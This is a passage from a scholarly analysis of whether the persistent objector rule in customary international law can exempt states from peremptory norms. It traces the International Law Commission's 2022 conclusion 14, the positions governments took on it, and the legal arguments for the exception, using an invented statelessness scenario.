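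Their modern example is state immunity. Most countries once gave foreign governments almost complete immunity from suit. From the late nineteenth century, courts and governments began to deny immunity for commercial dealings, and the United States formally followed in 1952. Other states did not generally accuse these countries of breaking the law. This is consistent with a right of withdrawal, but also with the ordinary way custom changes, as more and more states depart from an old rule until a new one replaces it.

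Bradley and Gulati make a better argument by comparing custom with constitutions. Constitutional designers usually make a rule hard to change only if they adopted it through a clear and demanding process. Custom forms by a much vaguer process, yet no state can withdraw from a customary rule on its own once the rule exists. In their view, the mismatch is worse for peremptory norms, which are even more binding. But the Commission's two-part test for those norms is also more demanding than the test for ordinary custom.

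They accept that there may be good reasons to restrict withdrawal in some areas, and suggest that the law might even refuse to exempt persistent objectors from certain rules. Their proposed right of withdrawal is therefore compatible with an exception for peremptory norms.

### Whether the rule protects consent

Charney thought the rule made no sense as a protection for consent. If custom rests on consent, a single refusal should be enough to exempt a state, and if it rests on something else, even repeated refusals should make no difference.

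The rule also does not exempt states that stayed silent, even if they had no stake in the matter at the time. Suppose a country with no fishing fleet ignored the emerging trawling ban in the earlier example and bought its first trawlers in 2020. The ban would bind that country, while Maravia is exempt because its government happened to have an interest in trawling while the ban was emerging and the diplomats to pursue it.

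One delegation proposed to bring the persistent objector rule closer to consent by letting a state object once and keep its exemption until it expressed support for the new customary rule. Wood saw some appeal in this but rejected it because silence can have legal force when circumstances call for a response. His reasoning is consistent with the rest of customary law, but not with a persistent objector rule based on consent.

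Elias thinks Charney offers a false choice, because consent can play a role in custom without being its sole basis, and a system can take account of dissent without letting every state choose its own law. He adds, following Martti Koskenniemi, that Charney never satisfactorily explained what makes custom binding if not consent. Charney's answer was the "societal context" of states, which Elias thinks often amounts to adding up their consent and dissent.

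Elias shows that the persistent objector rule can give consent some protection, but not that it protects consent generally. It protects only a determined government's ability to refuse a customary rule in time. Waldock's explanation accounts better for why states must object by a deadline and why silence binds them, since both help states make law without waiting for everyone to agree.

Custom never gave states a general guarantee of consent, so an exception for peremptory norms would take away only a right of refusal from states that had used it properly. This still needs a justification, and Brian Lepard's *Customary International Law* (2010) suggests what it would have to weigh. Lepard bases the persistent objector's exemption on respect for states' freedom and diversity, which he argues should "often – but not always" outweigh the community values that a rule serves.

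## What the exception says and how it works over time

In 2018 the International Law Commission left open whether a persistent objector can be exempt from a peremptory norm. In 2022 it concluded that a persistent objector cannot, in a separate project on peremptory norms that it had begun in 2015 while still working on custom. The commentary to the 2022 text also discusses what happens to a state that was exempt from a rule before the rule became peremptory, and how objections can stop a rule from becoming peremptory.

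### From an open question to an answer

Conclusion 15 of the 2018 text on custom ends by saying that the persistent objector rule is "without prejudice to any question concerning peremptory norms". Drafters use "without prejudice" to leave a matter undecided, so neither a state claiming an exemption from the ban on torture nor a state suing it could have relied on conclusion 15 to prove its case.

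In 2018, Spain told the Sixth Committee, the General Assembly's legal committee, that it regretted the lack of a clear statement that no state could persistently object to peremptory norms. Cyprus welcomed the paragraph as it stood.

In February 2018, Dire Tladi, a South African lawyer and the International Law Commission's special rapporteur on peremptory norms, submitted a set of draft conclusions in his *Third report on peremptory norms of general international law (jus cogens)* (Tladi, 2018). Under his draft, the persistent objector rule "is not applicable" because peremptory norms bind all subjects of international law. The Commission sent the draft to a drafting committee in July with his other proposals, according to its report on that session. It adopted a complete draft in 2019, invited governments to comment, and finished the text in 2022.

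The exception is now the third paragraph of conclusion 14: "The persistent objector rule does not apply to peremptory norms of general international law". The International Law Commission removed Tladi's reason from the text and put a fuller one in the commentary. A government that agrees with the result but not with the reasoning can therefore accept the text more easily.

The rest of conclusion 14 concerns conflicts between peremptory norms and ordinary custom. If a peremptory norm already exists, a conflicting rule of custom never comes into being, even if states follow the practice and accept it as law. If the peremptory norm is newer, the older custom ceases to exist to the extent of the conflict. Under conclusion 10, an existing treaty that conflicts with a new peremptory norm becomes void and terminates. The Commission therefore treats an objector's exemption much as it treats older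 custom and treaties, which lose their effect when they conflict with a new peremptory norm.

### How the Commission reasons

Paragraphs 9 to 12 of the commentary cover the exception. Paragraph 9 restates the persistent objector rule and the question left open in 2018. In paragraph 10, the International Law Commission derives the exception from two features of peremptory norms in conclusion 2. These norms rank above other rules, and they apply universally, so no state can be exempt from them.

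To support this, the Commission cites several rulings. In *Nada*, the Federal Supreme Court of Switzerland said that peremptory norms "were binding on all subjects of international law". The petitioner claimed that United Nations Security Council sanctions violated such norms. States must normally carry out the Security Council's binding decisions, but the court treated peremptory norms as the limit of that duty and therefore had to decide whether the sanctions violated them. No state was claiming an exemption as a persistent objector, so the court had no need to consider what effect an objection would have had.

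*Nada* is good evidence that a national court regarded peremptory norms as universal, but weaker evidence about whether persistent objectors are exempt. The same is true of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights' statement, in proceedings on the rights of undocumented migrants, that peremptory norms "bind all States". Of the rulings cited in paragraph 10, only the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights' ruling in *Domingues v. United States* answered an argument based on the persistent objector rule.

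Scholars had asked whether a peremptory norm can emerge if one or a few states persistently object. In paragraph 11, the Commission answers that it can. A few objections do not prevent a customary rule from forming, and only make the rule not opposable to the objectors. The rule is still general international law, so it can later become peremptory if the international community of states as a whole accepts that it allows no derogation. When that happens, "the effect of the persistent objection falls away".

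The Commission adds in paragraph 12 that objections from several states may be too few to stop a rule from becoming custom but enough to stop it from becoming peremptory. Under the exception, objecting states are therefore not exempt from peremptory norms, but they keep some power over which norms become peremptory.

### Two objectors among 193 states

Suppose that in 2005 a ban begins to form on making people stateless by taking away their nationality. The dates and the legal history are invented. Maravia, the fishing country from the earlier example, and its neighbour Belmora object at once. Both keep objecting and meet all the other conditions for persistent objectors.

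By 2014 the ban has become customary law and binds 191 of the United Nations' 193 members, including some that never expressed a view on it. In 2019 Maravia strips an exiled journalist of her only nationality. Other governments may condemn the decision, but they cannot invoke the customary ban against Maravia.

Over the next few years, states increasingly say that no government may contract out of the ban. By 2024, 180 of them accept this. Another 11 observe the ban but think states should be free to agree on exceptions. Maravia and Belmora still reject the ban. If the 180 amount to a "very large and representative majority", the norm is now peremptory and binds all 193 states. In that case, Maravia breaks international law when it makes a second journalist stateless in 2025, and any other state may demand that it stop.

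Maravia never dropped its objection. Its exemption ended because other states came to regard the rule as peremptory, and more protest notes in 2023 would not have preserved the exemption.

Maravia cannot escape the ban by other legal means either. A new treaty with Belmora allowing each government to denationalise its dissidents would be void, and an existing one would terminate. A reservation to a convention containing the ban would not release Maravia from the peremptory norm, though it might have preserved Maravia's objection if the ban were only ordinary custom. Under conclusion 18, Maravia also could not rely on the general excuses that sometimes prevent a breach of international law from being wrongful.

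The 11 states also lose the option of agreeing on exceptions to the ban among themselves, which they had until 2024. They objected only to the ban's higher rank, never to the ban itself, but the higher rank applies to them as well.

Sometimes an objector never has an exemption to lose. If states had accepted the ban as law and as peremptory at the same time, it would have bound Maravia from the beginning. The words "falls away" apply when a rule is ordinary custom for some years before becoming peremptory.

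### What happens to earlier conduct

The International Law Commission does not say in this part of the commentary whether the loss of an exemption is retroactive. The wording suggests that it is not, since an effect can fall away only if it existed before. The Commission's rule on treaties supports this reading. When a new peremptory norm terminates a treaty, rights and situations already created by carrying out the treaty survive, but the parties may maintain them only to the extent that doing so does not itself conflict with the norm.

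If the same approach applies to objectors, Maravia's 2019 decision did not break the ban, and the change in 2024 does not make it a breach. But Maravia may have to restore the first journalist's nationality, because keeping her stateless would conflict with the norm after 2024. This is an argument by analogy, and a court might instead hold that Maravia completed a lawful act in 2019 and owes her nothing.

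States would probably dispute the date on which the ban became peremptory because, as with ordinary custom, nobody announces it. Maravia might sincerely think in 2025 that too few states had accepted the ban as peremptory.

In conclusion 21, the Commission recommends a procedure for disagreements like this, and it says that conclusion 14 should be read together with it. A state that relies on a peremptory norm to claim that another rule is invalid or has ended should notify the states concerned in writing and say what it proposes to do. Those states should normally have at least three months to object. If one does, the states should look for a peaceful solution. If they find none within twelve months and the objecting state offers to go to the International Court of Justice or another procedure that ends in a binding decision, the state making the claim should wait for the outcome before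 acting.

It is unclear how well this procedure fits a persistent objector. The claimant in the example would be arguing that Maravia was no longer exempt from a rule, not that any rule had become invalid. A cautious government might still give notice, since Maravia had been free to act as it did for ten years. But the procedure is a recommendation, and a claimant would not forfeit its claim by ignoring it.

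### When enough states object

If forty states instead object to the ban from the beginning, including every country in one region, the other 153 make up about 79 per cent of the total.

If the ban becomes custom despite this, those of the forty that meet the conditions for persistent objectors are exempt. The ban is then unlikely to become peremptory. The International Law Commission sets no numerical threshold, so it is unclear whether 153 states are a "very large" majority, and they are hardly a representative one if a whole region is missing. In this example, the exempt states keep their exemption because the forty's opposition has stopped the ban from becoming peremptory, which would have ended the exemption.

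The answer is harder if the forty states are scattered across the world, so that a majority in every region supports the ban. Nobody can then object that a region is missing, and the only question is whether 79 per cent is enough. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about that, and the Commission's text does little to settle it.

The first step is also open to question, because ordinary custom needs broad acceptance too, and forty objections might prevent it. A group large enough to keep a norm from becoming peremptory might often be large enough to keep it from becoming custom, and then no objector would need an exemption. The Commission is probably right that the two thresholds differ, but few cases may fall between them.

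States that are not persistent objectors can also help prevent a rule from becoming peremptory. The 11 states in the first example, which accepted the ban as law but not its higher rank, would count against its peremptory status. A state that first objected in 2016 would seem to count against it too. Its objection came two years too late to exempt it from the customary rule, but the international community had not yet accepted the rule's higher rank, and that state's opinion was part of the evidence on that point.

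A government that wants to avoid a peremptory norm therefore needs other states to object too, more than it needs a perfect record of its own objections. Even a state that has protested consistently for sixty years loses its exemption if almost all other states accept the norm as peremptory. If forty states object, they may keep the norm from becoming peremptory even if their records are patchy, although some of them would not qualify as persistent objectors, so the ordinary customary rule would bind them.

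### Why the same objection is weaker later

A minority of states that could have prevented a norm from becoming peremptory may be unable to undo it afterward. The International Law Commission calls the threshold for modifying such a norm "very high". Modification requires a new practice that states accept as law, and the international community of states as a whole must also accept the new rule as peremptory.

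Tladi (2024), in *The UN ILC's Draft Conclusions on the Peremptory Norms*, applies the same standard to "demotion", the loss of a norm's peremptory status. He writes that a very large and representative majority of states would have to turn against that status, and that four or even ten dissenting states would be far too few.

Tladi's numbers are easy to accept, but under his standard a norm can, surprisingly, stay peremptory after losing the support it would need to become peremptory. Suppose support for the peremptory status of the statelessness ban falls from 180 states to 120 by 2040. Those 120 would be too few to make the norm peremptory if it were new, but the other 73 would be too few to demote it. On Tladi's account, the ban would stay peremptory and continue to bind Maravia, although the majority that ended Maravia's exemption no longer existed.

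There is a case for Tladi's view of demotion. If a norm lost its peremptory rank whenever support fell below the original threshold, a government planning an atrocity could try to gather just enough allies to reopen the question. But in its conclusions, the Commission said only that peremptory norms can in principle be modified. Tladi's view is a reasonable extension of the definition, though governments have not explicitly agreed to it.

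### What governments have said

The International Law Commission collected government statements on the exception in a footnote to its commentary, and most of the clear ones support it. Iran said in 2013 that the persistent objector "had no place in the formation of *jus cogens*". In 2016, Iceland called the two ideas incompatible on behalf of the five Nordic countries, which include Norway, the objector in *Fisheries*. Chile, Mexico, El Salvador, Slovenia and South Africa took the same position that year.

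Some of the other statements are weaker evidence. Brazil in 2016 and Cyprus in 2018 only welcomed the Commission's decision to leave the question open, which a government could do whatever its own view. Cyprus later took a position. In an October 2022 debate, its delegate said that the persistent objector rule should not apply to peremptory norms because those norms rank higher than other rules, according to the United Nations' summary, *Sixth Committee Speakers Tackle Identification, Application of Peremptory Norms-Jus Cogens Concept*.

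In 2016, Greece also doubted that a state could be a persistent objector to general principles of law, a much broader category than peremptory norms. The Nordic countries welcomed the persistent objector rule but asked the Commission to consider what kind of rule a state was objecting to, particularly where that rule protected individuals. These positions would limit the persistent objector rule in areas where conclusion 14 does not.

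The United Kingdom was more critical. In 2022 its delegate said that persistent objections made while a customary rule is forming are relevant to whether states as a whole have accepted the rule as peremptory, particularly if the objectors are "specifically affected". The government had already made this point to the Commission in writing. The delegate also said that Britain still doubted there was enough state practice to support the exception itself.

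The British point about acceptance largely agrees with paragraph 12 of the commentary. Britain adds an emphasis on specifically affected states, which could matter a great deal when there are few objectors. In the first example, suppose that Maravia and Belmora were the only countries that still made people stateless. The Commission's approach would treat them as two dissenters among 193 states, but the British approach might give them more weight because the ban would change only their conduct.

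Giving extra weight to the states most affected makes sense for a rule on navigation, but is harder to defend for candidate peremptory norms. In one sense, a ban on torture most affects the governments that torture. Their victims are affected much more, but have no say in whether the ban becomes peremptory. If Britain's test gave such governments extra influence, it would make peremptory norms hardest to establish where they were most needed. The British statement does not go that far, and the test could be confined to states with a legitimate interest, but someone would then have to decide which interests are legitimate.

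The doubt about practice is a more direct challenge to conclusion 14. Britain said there was little evidence that peremptory norms bind persistent objectors, though it did not claim that objectors are exempt. The Commission's footnote cites mainly statements made in debates, rather than disputes in which a state claimed an exemption and failed. This matters if the exception is a separate rule of custom, because it would then need state practice of its own. The Commission presents the exception as a consequence of what peremptory norms are, and on that view it is enough to prove that a norm is peremptory.

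Russia objected on principle in the October 2022 debate. The United Nations reports that the Russian delegate repeated his country's doubts about how the notion of an "international community of States as a whole" fits with the exception, and maintained that no obligation can arise against a state's will. He also complained that the Commission had not taken proper account of Russia's comments. This purely voluntarist view would rule out the result in the example, where 180 states end Maravia's exemption, and is hard to reconcile with much of ordinary custom too. Tladi, in *The UN ILC's Draft Conclusions of Peremptory Norms*, accepts that creating obligations without states' consent is "nothing short of revolutionary", but counts it among the less contested effects of peremptory norms.

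Morocco criticized the majority test, calling a majority an imprecise notion, and preferred unanimity. The summary of its remarks does not mention persistent objectors. If every state had to accept a norm before it became peremptory, Maravia alone could block the statelessness ban. The exception would also almost never apply, because no state would still be objecting when a peremptory norm emerged.

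Other speakers accepted a majority but wanted it to be broad. Viet Nam asked for acceptance across regions, legal systems and levels of development. Portugal wanted the majority to reflect the world's legal systems and cultures. Either test would help the forty objectors in the second example more than the two in the first.

Armenia's delegate disagreed from the opposite direction, saying that peremptory norms had gained recognition on the foundation of moral law, not state practice, and that courts had taken the lead. He said the norms on the Commission's list would not have passed the Commission's own test when they emerged. If he is right, forty objecting states should not be able to keep the prohibition of a grave wrong off the list by withholding their acceptance. But Tladi reports that Armenia was the only state to oppose the basic method of identification. Even the United States and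 Israel, which he describes as the project's biggest critics, did not share its view.

On balance, these statements favour the exception. At least a dozen states have plainly supported it, Russia has rejected the idea behind it, and Britain doubts the evidence. But few of the 193 states have addressed the point individually. The silence of the rest is slight evidence of agreement at best, because a debate on a Commission text covers many topics and delegates have no particular need to comment on one paragraph of one conclusion.

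### What the General Assembly did with the text

In 2022 the International Law Commission asked the General Assembly to take note of its conclusions, attach them to a resolution, spread them as widely as possible, and commend them to states and everyone who has to identify peremptory norms. Governments could not agree, and the Assembly postponed the matter until the following year.

According to Tladi, the main obstacle was the annex of eight norms, especially the right of self-determination, rather than the exception for persistent objectors. A Slovak diplomat, Matúš Košuth, drafted a resolution that followed the Commission's request. The United States and Morocco did not want to attach the conclusions, so Australia proposed attaching them without mentioning the list of norms. The chair of the negotiations then put this compromise under a "silence procedure", in which a text passes unless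 a government objects before a deadline.

Six governments objected. South Africa and Sierra Leone supported a resolution and objected only to protect their original position after others had broken the silence. China, Morocco and Cameroon objected because of the annex. Russia also objected, though Tladi says the annex was not its reason. He also says all four opponents are accused of breaching norms on the list. Tladi is not neutral, since he wrote the drafts these states were resisting, but he says their views still count as evidence of what states accept.

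Because the Sixth Committee works by consensus, four states could block a resolution that merely took note of a text, but on the Commission's account of peremptory norms they could not stop the ban on genocide from becoming peremptory or exempt themselves from it afterwards. Portugal's delegate had warned in the October debate that consensus "cannot be used as a veto".

Governments agreed on a text a year later. The Sixth Committee (2023) approved it without a vote on 17 November, and the General Assembly adopted it without a vote on 7 December as resolution 78/109. The Assembly welcomed the completion of the International Law Commission's work on peremptory norms and took note of the conclusions, the annex and the commentaries, as well as the range of comments that governments had made on them. It did not attach the conclusions to the resolution or commend them, and it scheduled no further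 debate.

Britain accepted the resolution but not everything in the conclusions. In the United Kingdom Mission to the United Nations' *Explanation of Position* (2023), the British delegate said that the conclusions "do not in all respects reflect current law or practice" and that the government stood by its earlier submissions, which include its doubt about the exception. He welcomed the fact that the Assembly had taken note of states' comments as well.

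### What legal weight the answer carries

Conclusion 14 does not bind any state or court. The International Law Commission's conclusions are a "subsidiary means" of determining the law, so a judge may use them to find out what the law is, but they do not create it. In conclusion 9, the Commission gives the work of expert bodies the same role. A judge deciding Maravia's case would have to be satisfied that the exception is correct, and could not simply cite paragraph 3 as if it were a statute.

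Tladi argues that neither "take note" nor "commend" amounts to approval, and that the conclusions would have had the same formal status whichever term the General Assembly used. At a conference in Miami, he said that the Commission's work has "to be able to stand on its own two feet".

He is right about formal status, but the weight of the Commission's conclusions also depends on how states receive them. For the exception, the best evidence of this is what governments said about persistent objectors. The resolution is much weaker evidence, because governments negotiated mainly about a list of norms and took note of the text and the criticism together. In Maravia's case, the claimant could rely on the Nordic countries, Mexico and the others, while Maravia could cite Russia's dissent and Britain's doubt about practice. The claimant would have the stronger argument on this point, but it would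 still have to prove that the statelessness ban had become peremptory before 2025.

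## Whether the legal arguments for the exception succeed

As Britain pointed out, there is little evidence of state practice supporting the exception, so its defenders rely heavily on legal argument. The International Law Commission bases its argument on the universality and superior rank of peremptory norms, and Tladi adds an argument based on the ban on derogation. Lawyers can make three more arguments, based on states' consent to the category of peremptory norms, the way an objector's exemption operates, and the sources of these norms.

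### Universality and superior rank

The Commission's argument runs:

1. Peremptory norms apply to every state.
2. They rank above all other rules of international law, including the persistent objector rule.
3. The persistent objector rule therefore cannot exempt a state from them.

The first premise, that peremptory norms apply to every state, seems to assume what the argument is supposed to prove, that no state is exempt. A lawyer for Maravia could answer that these norms apply to every state except persistent objectors, and the premise would give the claimant no independent reason to disagree. General custom also applies to all states, yet persistent objectors can be exempt from it. Article 53 doesn't give the claimant a reason either, because it refers to "general international law" without mentioning universality.

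The second premise is doubtful because rank matters only when two rules conflict. In *Jurisdictional Immunities of the State* (2012), Italy argued that peremptory norms outranked Germany's immunity from claims over wartime crimes. The International Court of Justice found no conflict, because immunity determines whether a court may hear a claim, not whether the conduct was lawful. Maravia could argue that there is no conflict in its case either. It claims only that the ban on making people stateless does not bind it, without relying on a rival norm that entitles it to do so.

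The claimant might reply that Maravia does rely on a rule, the persistent objector rule. Green calls it a "rule about rules" because it concerns whether a customary rule applies to a state, not what that rule requires. Maravia's exemption also differs from immunity because it would make the conduct itself lawful. This is a fair point, but the exemption conflicts with the ban only if the ban covers Maravia. The ban's superior rank therefore adds little until someone has separately shown that the ban binds every state.

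The claim that peremptory norms bind every state is not circular if it describes how states and courts actually treat those norms, and there is some evidence that it does. In *Belhas v. Ya'alon* (2008), which Tladi cites, a United States federal appeals court described peremptory norms as "so universally accepted that all States are deemed to be bound". But a norm that every state accepts has no persistent objectors, so the court's reasoning does not explain whether a state that refused to accept the norm would be bound.

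Members of the Commission also disagreed over the conclusion that peremptory norms are universal, superior and protective of fundamental values. According to Tladi's *The International Law Commission's Draft Conclusions on Peremptory Norms*, more than twenty members supported it, while seven opposed all or part of it. The opponents complained that practice did not support the conclusion and that it seemed to add new requirements to Article 53. China, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States disagreed with it in the General Assembly's legal committee in 2017, although Britain did not necessarily dispute its content.

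Tladi makes a better version of the argument, based on the burden of proof. If peremptory norms apply universally as a starting point, anyone who claims an exemption must show "clear and unequivocal practice" in support of it, and Tladi could not find a single example. Britain puts the burden on the other side, asking for practice showing that peremptory norms bind persistent objectors. Because there is so little practice either way, the answer may depend on which side has to produce it.

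The burden of proof should fall on the objector because the persistent objector rule is an exception based on practice, and it should extend no further than that practice, which concerns matters such as fishing limits and herbicides. The closest thing to a counterexample is Britain's objection to the ban on reprisals against civilians, because the Commission's list of peremptory norms includes the "basic rules" of humanitarian law. But the Commission does not say which rules are basic, so the example is weak evidence. The burden-of-proof argument makes it more likely than not that the rule does not exempt states from peremptory norms, without assuming that conclusion from the outset.

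### Derogation by a single state

Tladi also argues that letting the persistent objector rule apply to peremptory norms would "by definition" imply that states may derogate from them. Yeini gives the same reason for the exception. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Two states cannot set a peremptory norm aside between themselves by treaty.
2. A persistent objector would set the norm aside alone, and in its relations with every other state.
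3. One state cannot have a greater power to set the norm aside than two states acting together.

Maravia's lawyer would attack the second step. Derogating from a norm means setting aside a rule that would otherwise apply. Maravia objected to the statelessness ban from the beginning, so the lawyer would argue that the ban never bound it and there was nothing to set aside.

The international lawyer Orakhelashvili lends this answer some support in *Immunity, Derogation and the ILC*. He says peremptory norms serve to deny legal validity to interstate deals that approve or recognise the results of a breach, such as a peace settlement that purports to give Russia title to the Ukrainian territory it has conquered. An objection needs no other state's agreement, so it is not a deal. However, Orakhelashvili was writing about state immunity and territorial settlements, and he does not draw this conclusion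 about persistent objectors.

The Commission takes a broader view of derogation. In its work on reservations to treaties, it said that the ban covers "all legal acts, including unilateral acts". It later applied this to promises, so a government's public undertaking to do something that a peremptory norm forbids creates no obligation. But an objection differs from a promise because it tries to prevent an obligation from arising rather than to create one. The Commission's rule on reservations does not extend the ban to objections either, because a state that makes a reservation stays bound only by peremptory norms that already bind it.

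The claimant's best reply comes from the law on older treaties. If Maravia and Belmora had agreed in 2003 that each could denationalise its dissidents, their treaty would not have conflicted with any peremptory norm, because none existed on the subject. It would still terminate in 2024, when such a norm emerged. The law therefore already ends some arrangements that were lawful when states made them. It would be strange if Maravia lost a freedom it had secured by treaty but kept that freedom because it had also protested.

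That result would be strange but not contradictory. Some legal systems let people gamble but refuse to enforce gambling debts, so the law can allow an activity while denying effect to agreements about it. A power to contract out would also threaten the norm more than a power to object persistently, because any group of states could use it at any time, while few states would ever meet the conditions for persistent objection.

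The third step therefore depends on what states mean when they accept that a norm allows no derogation. If they mean that no state may escape the norm in any way, the exception is part of what they have accepted, and a claimant can prove it from their statements. If they mean only that treaties contrary to the norm are void, the exception needs some other support. Governments seldom specify which they mean. Only about a dozen have plainly rejected persistent objection to peremptory norms, and these seem to hold the broader view.

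### Consent to the category

Some lawyers base the authority of peremptory norms on the consent of states. Casis, in *Conclusions and Questions*, attributes this view to scholars such as Merlin Magallona, a fellow Filipino jurist, and thinks that it now prevails. It yields an argument for the exception that does not require Maravia to have accepted the statelessness ban itself:

1. States consented to a category of norms that allow no derogation, most clearly in Article 53 of the Vienna Convention.
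2. They also agreed that the international community of states as a whole would determine which norms belong to it, without each state having a veto.
3. A state that consented to this procedure has consented to its results, including norms that it opposes.

A state can consent to a process that later binds it to results it opposes. Members of the United Nations, for example, agreed in its Charter to carry out the Security Council's binding decisions, so they must carry out even those they disagree with. This makes "a consensual process with a non-consensual result" less puzzling than it seems to Dinah Shelton, an American scholar whom Casis quotes.

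Others object that the argument is circular. As Robert Kolb explains the objection, peremptory norms exist to limit what states can do by consent, so consent cannot also be their foundation (his account is discussed in Tladi 2016, *First report on jus cogens*). Dan Dubois also finds circular reasoning in consent-based theories. Evan Criddle and Evan Fox-Decent ask why states that joined a consensus could not later leave it. If states created the norm by their will, it seems they could also undo it.

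Judge Walther Schücking gave an early answer to this in his opinion in the 1934 *Oscar Chinn* case, decided by the International Court's predecessor. Tladi reports that Schücking based a rule's peremptory character on states' agreement to the rule and their undertaking that no group of them would alter it among themselves. This is not circular, because states can use their consent to limit what they can do by consent later, just as business partners can agree that no two of them may change the partnership contract. However, the undertaking binds only the states that gave it.

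The first premise, that states have agreed to the category of peremptory norms, was false of France in 1970. France had cast the only vote against the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties in 1969, largely because of its provisions on peremptory norms, and has never joined. If a peremptory norm bound France in 1970 despite its objection, the reason cannot have been that France had agreed to the category.

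A defender of the argument could say that France has since accepted the concept of peremptory norms, but the evidence of its consent is weak. Andreas Paulus, a German international lawyer, wrote in 2005 that "the last consistent opponent among States, France" was reportedly willing to accept the concept. Tladi quotes him and adds that states no longer question the existence of peremptory norms. Paulus's report is second-hand and describes only willingness, though silence over many years strengthens the evidence a little. France could also accept the category without accepting everything the Commission says about it. In 2017 it was among the governments that disagreed with the conclusion on universality and superior rank, from which the Commission derives the exception.

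Even if the category of peremptory norms has become part of customary law, France could still claim to be exempt as a persistent objector, because it objected to the category in 1969, when any such custom was arguably still forming. Answering that no state can persistently object to the existence of peremptory norms would assume a version of the exception in order to prove it. If France has dropped its opposition, its exemption has lapsed in the ordinary way and the problem no longer arises in practice. But the argument would then have succeeded only because one government changed its mind, which another government might not do.

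The argument is more useful against a state like Maravia, if Maravia has joined the Vienna Convention, because by joining it accepted a procedure that lets other states create peremptory norms over its opposition. But Article 53 is about the validity of treaties. A government could have agreed in 1969 that a treaty to trade in slaves would be void without considering whether the underlying ban would bind a state that had objected to it. Consent to Article 53 supports the exception only if the ban on derogation is read broadly, so this argument is uncertain for the same reason as the previous one.

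### Exemptions between pairs and duties owed to all

Another argument begins with the limited effect of a persistent objection, which only makes the rule non-opposable to the objector.

1. Non-opposability operates between pairs of states: the objector on one side, and each state that might invoke the rule on the other.
2. Peremptory norms create obligations *erga omnes*, which each state owes to the international community as a whole.
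3. An exemption that operates between pairs of states cannot release a state from an obligation owed to the whole community.

The argument is appealing because of how waiver works. Belmora can release Maravia from a duty owed to Belmora alone, but no single state can release Maravia from a duty owed to everyone.

But a persistent objector is not asking for a waiver, since it becomes exempt without other states' agreement. If none of the other 192 states can invoke the rule against Maravia, it is hard to see to whom Maravia still owes the duty. The second premise also concerns only to whom the duty is owed. It does not show that every state owes it, which is the point in dispute.

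The argument would be stronger if an exemption depended on other states' toleration, which counted in Norway's favour in *Fisheries*. A state that tolerated an objector could then give up only its own claims, not those of the community. But the Commission does not require toleration, so anyone making this version of the argument would first have to replace the Commission's account of how a state becomes a persistent objector.

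Even if the argument worked, it would also bind persistent objectors to some norms that are not peremptory. Such norms can create obligations *erga omnes* too, and the earlier ban on trawling in the high seas might well do so. Maravia would then lose its exemption from the ban, although nobody claims that the ban is peremptory. Someone who wants to protect the oceans may welcome that result, but it does not support an exception confined to peremptory norms.

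### General principles of law

The Statute of the International Court of Justice lists general principles of law, such as the duty to act in good faith, as a third source of law beside treaties and custom. Lawyers traditionally find these principles by looking for what national legal systems have in common.

1. The persistent objector rule is an exception to customary law.
2. Some peremptory norms rest on general principles of law.
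3. The persistent objector rule therefore cannot exempt a state from those norms.

If both premises are true, a state could prove that it had always objected to the custom and still be bound by the general principle. The first premise fits the text of conclusion 15, which mentions only customary law, and Greece's doubts about objecting to general principles also support it.

The second premise is more doubtful. Tladi reads the Commission's text as making general principles a possible but uncommon basis for peremptory norms. In 2017, Croatia thought that general principles could be a basis, Germany and the Czech Republic doubted that any source other than custom could be, and China, Spain and the United States saw no support for including them.

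The listed norms also correspond little to principles of national law, according to Casis. He seems right about the prohibition of aggression and the right of self-determination, which concern relations between states and the status of whole peoples. The prohibitions of slavery and torture are better candidates, because national laws widely forbid people to enslave or mistreat one another. Shelton points out that national courts also generally refuse to enforce contracts that offend public policy. This supports the idea that some agreements are void, but it does not show which international norms make them void.

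The argument leaves a persistent objector exempt from any peremptory norm that rests on custom alone, which on the Commission's account is the usual case. It also binds the objector to every general principle, peremptory or not, because the argument depends on a norm's source rather than its rank. It would therefore justify a different limit on the persistent objector rule, closer to the one Greece has suggested and overlapping only partly with conclusion 14.

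### What precedent adds

Courts have said little that a claimant could cite in place of these arguments. Only *Domingues* answered a persistent objector directly.

*Siderman de Blake v. Argentina* (1992) may be the most useful of the other rulings that the Commission cites. A family sued Argentina in the United States over torture by its former military government. The appeals court said that custom rests on the consent of states and does not bind a persistent objector, but that peremptory norms "transcend such consent". This is the distinction that the exception requires, but the court did not need it to decide the case, because Argentina was not claiming to be a persistent objector to the ban on torture.

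Much older cases point against the exception. Yeini describes how, in *Le Louis* (1817), the English judge William Scott found that the prohibition of the slave trade did not extend to France, which had rejected it. In *The Antelope* (1825), Chief Justice John Marshall of the United States Supreme Court called the slave trade contrary to the law of nature, but held that it did not breach the law of nations for states that had not accepted the ban. Both decisions show how a law of slavery based on each state's consent worked, but neither refutes the exception, because the modern category of peremptory norms did not yet exist and there was no general customary ban on the trade from which a state could be exempt.

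The lack of precedent is easier to understand if courts have rarely upheld the persistent objector rule. A sceptic writing for the University of Liverpool claims that no court has ever applied it and that only a few states have relied on it in real disputes. Green would call this too pessimistic, but both accounts imply that courts have had few occasions to limit the rule. Tladi found no objector exempt from a peremptory norm, but this is weaker evidence than it appears, because if few objectors have succeeded against any norm, we would expect few or none to have succeeded against such a small class of norms.

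Scholars offer more support than courts. Green describes the exception as the majority view, and Bradley and Gulati, who criticize the current rules on opting out, state it as existing law. Their agreement makes a judge more likely to apply the exception, although scholars' statements are not state practice. The precedents are probably too few to establish the exception as a separate rule of custom. They are more persuasive as evidence of how far the persistent objector rule extends, because that rule is itself an exception that must be proved.

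### Human rights norms that are not peremptory

*Rethinking the Persistent Objector Doctrine in International Human Rights Law* (Lau, 2005) proposes restricting persistent objection in human rights law generally, not just for peremptory norms. Under this proposal, Maravia could have relied in 2019 on its objections to the statelessness ban only if it was unclear whether the custom was "ripe", or fully formed. Since any state may argue that a rule has not yet formed, this would leave very little of the persistent objector rule in human rights cases.

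The question affects rights that governments still dispute. *The value of the persistent objector doctrine in international human rights law* (2019) considers whether a state could legitimately use persistent objection to avoid duties concerning sexual orientation and gender identity, once those duties become custom. The Commission's list of eight norms includes no specific mention of such rights. If the exception covers only peremptory norms, an early and persistent objector could avoid being bound by most new customary rules of this kind.

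The arguments that best support conclusion 14 do not extend to customary human rights norms that are not peremptory. States can by definition contract out of an ordinary customary norm, so the argument from derogation does not apply. Nor have states agreed to treat human rights as a category from which no state can be exempt. Lau stresses the tension between persistent objection and the assumption in human rights law that its norms are universal. But saying that everyone has a right to a nationality does not settle which states have a customary duty to respect that right, and a claimant who assumes that all states do is again arguing in a circle.

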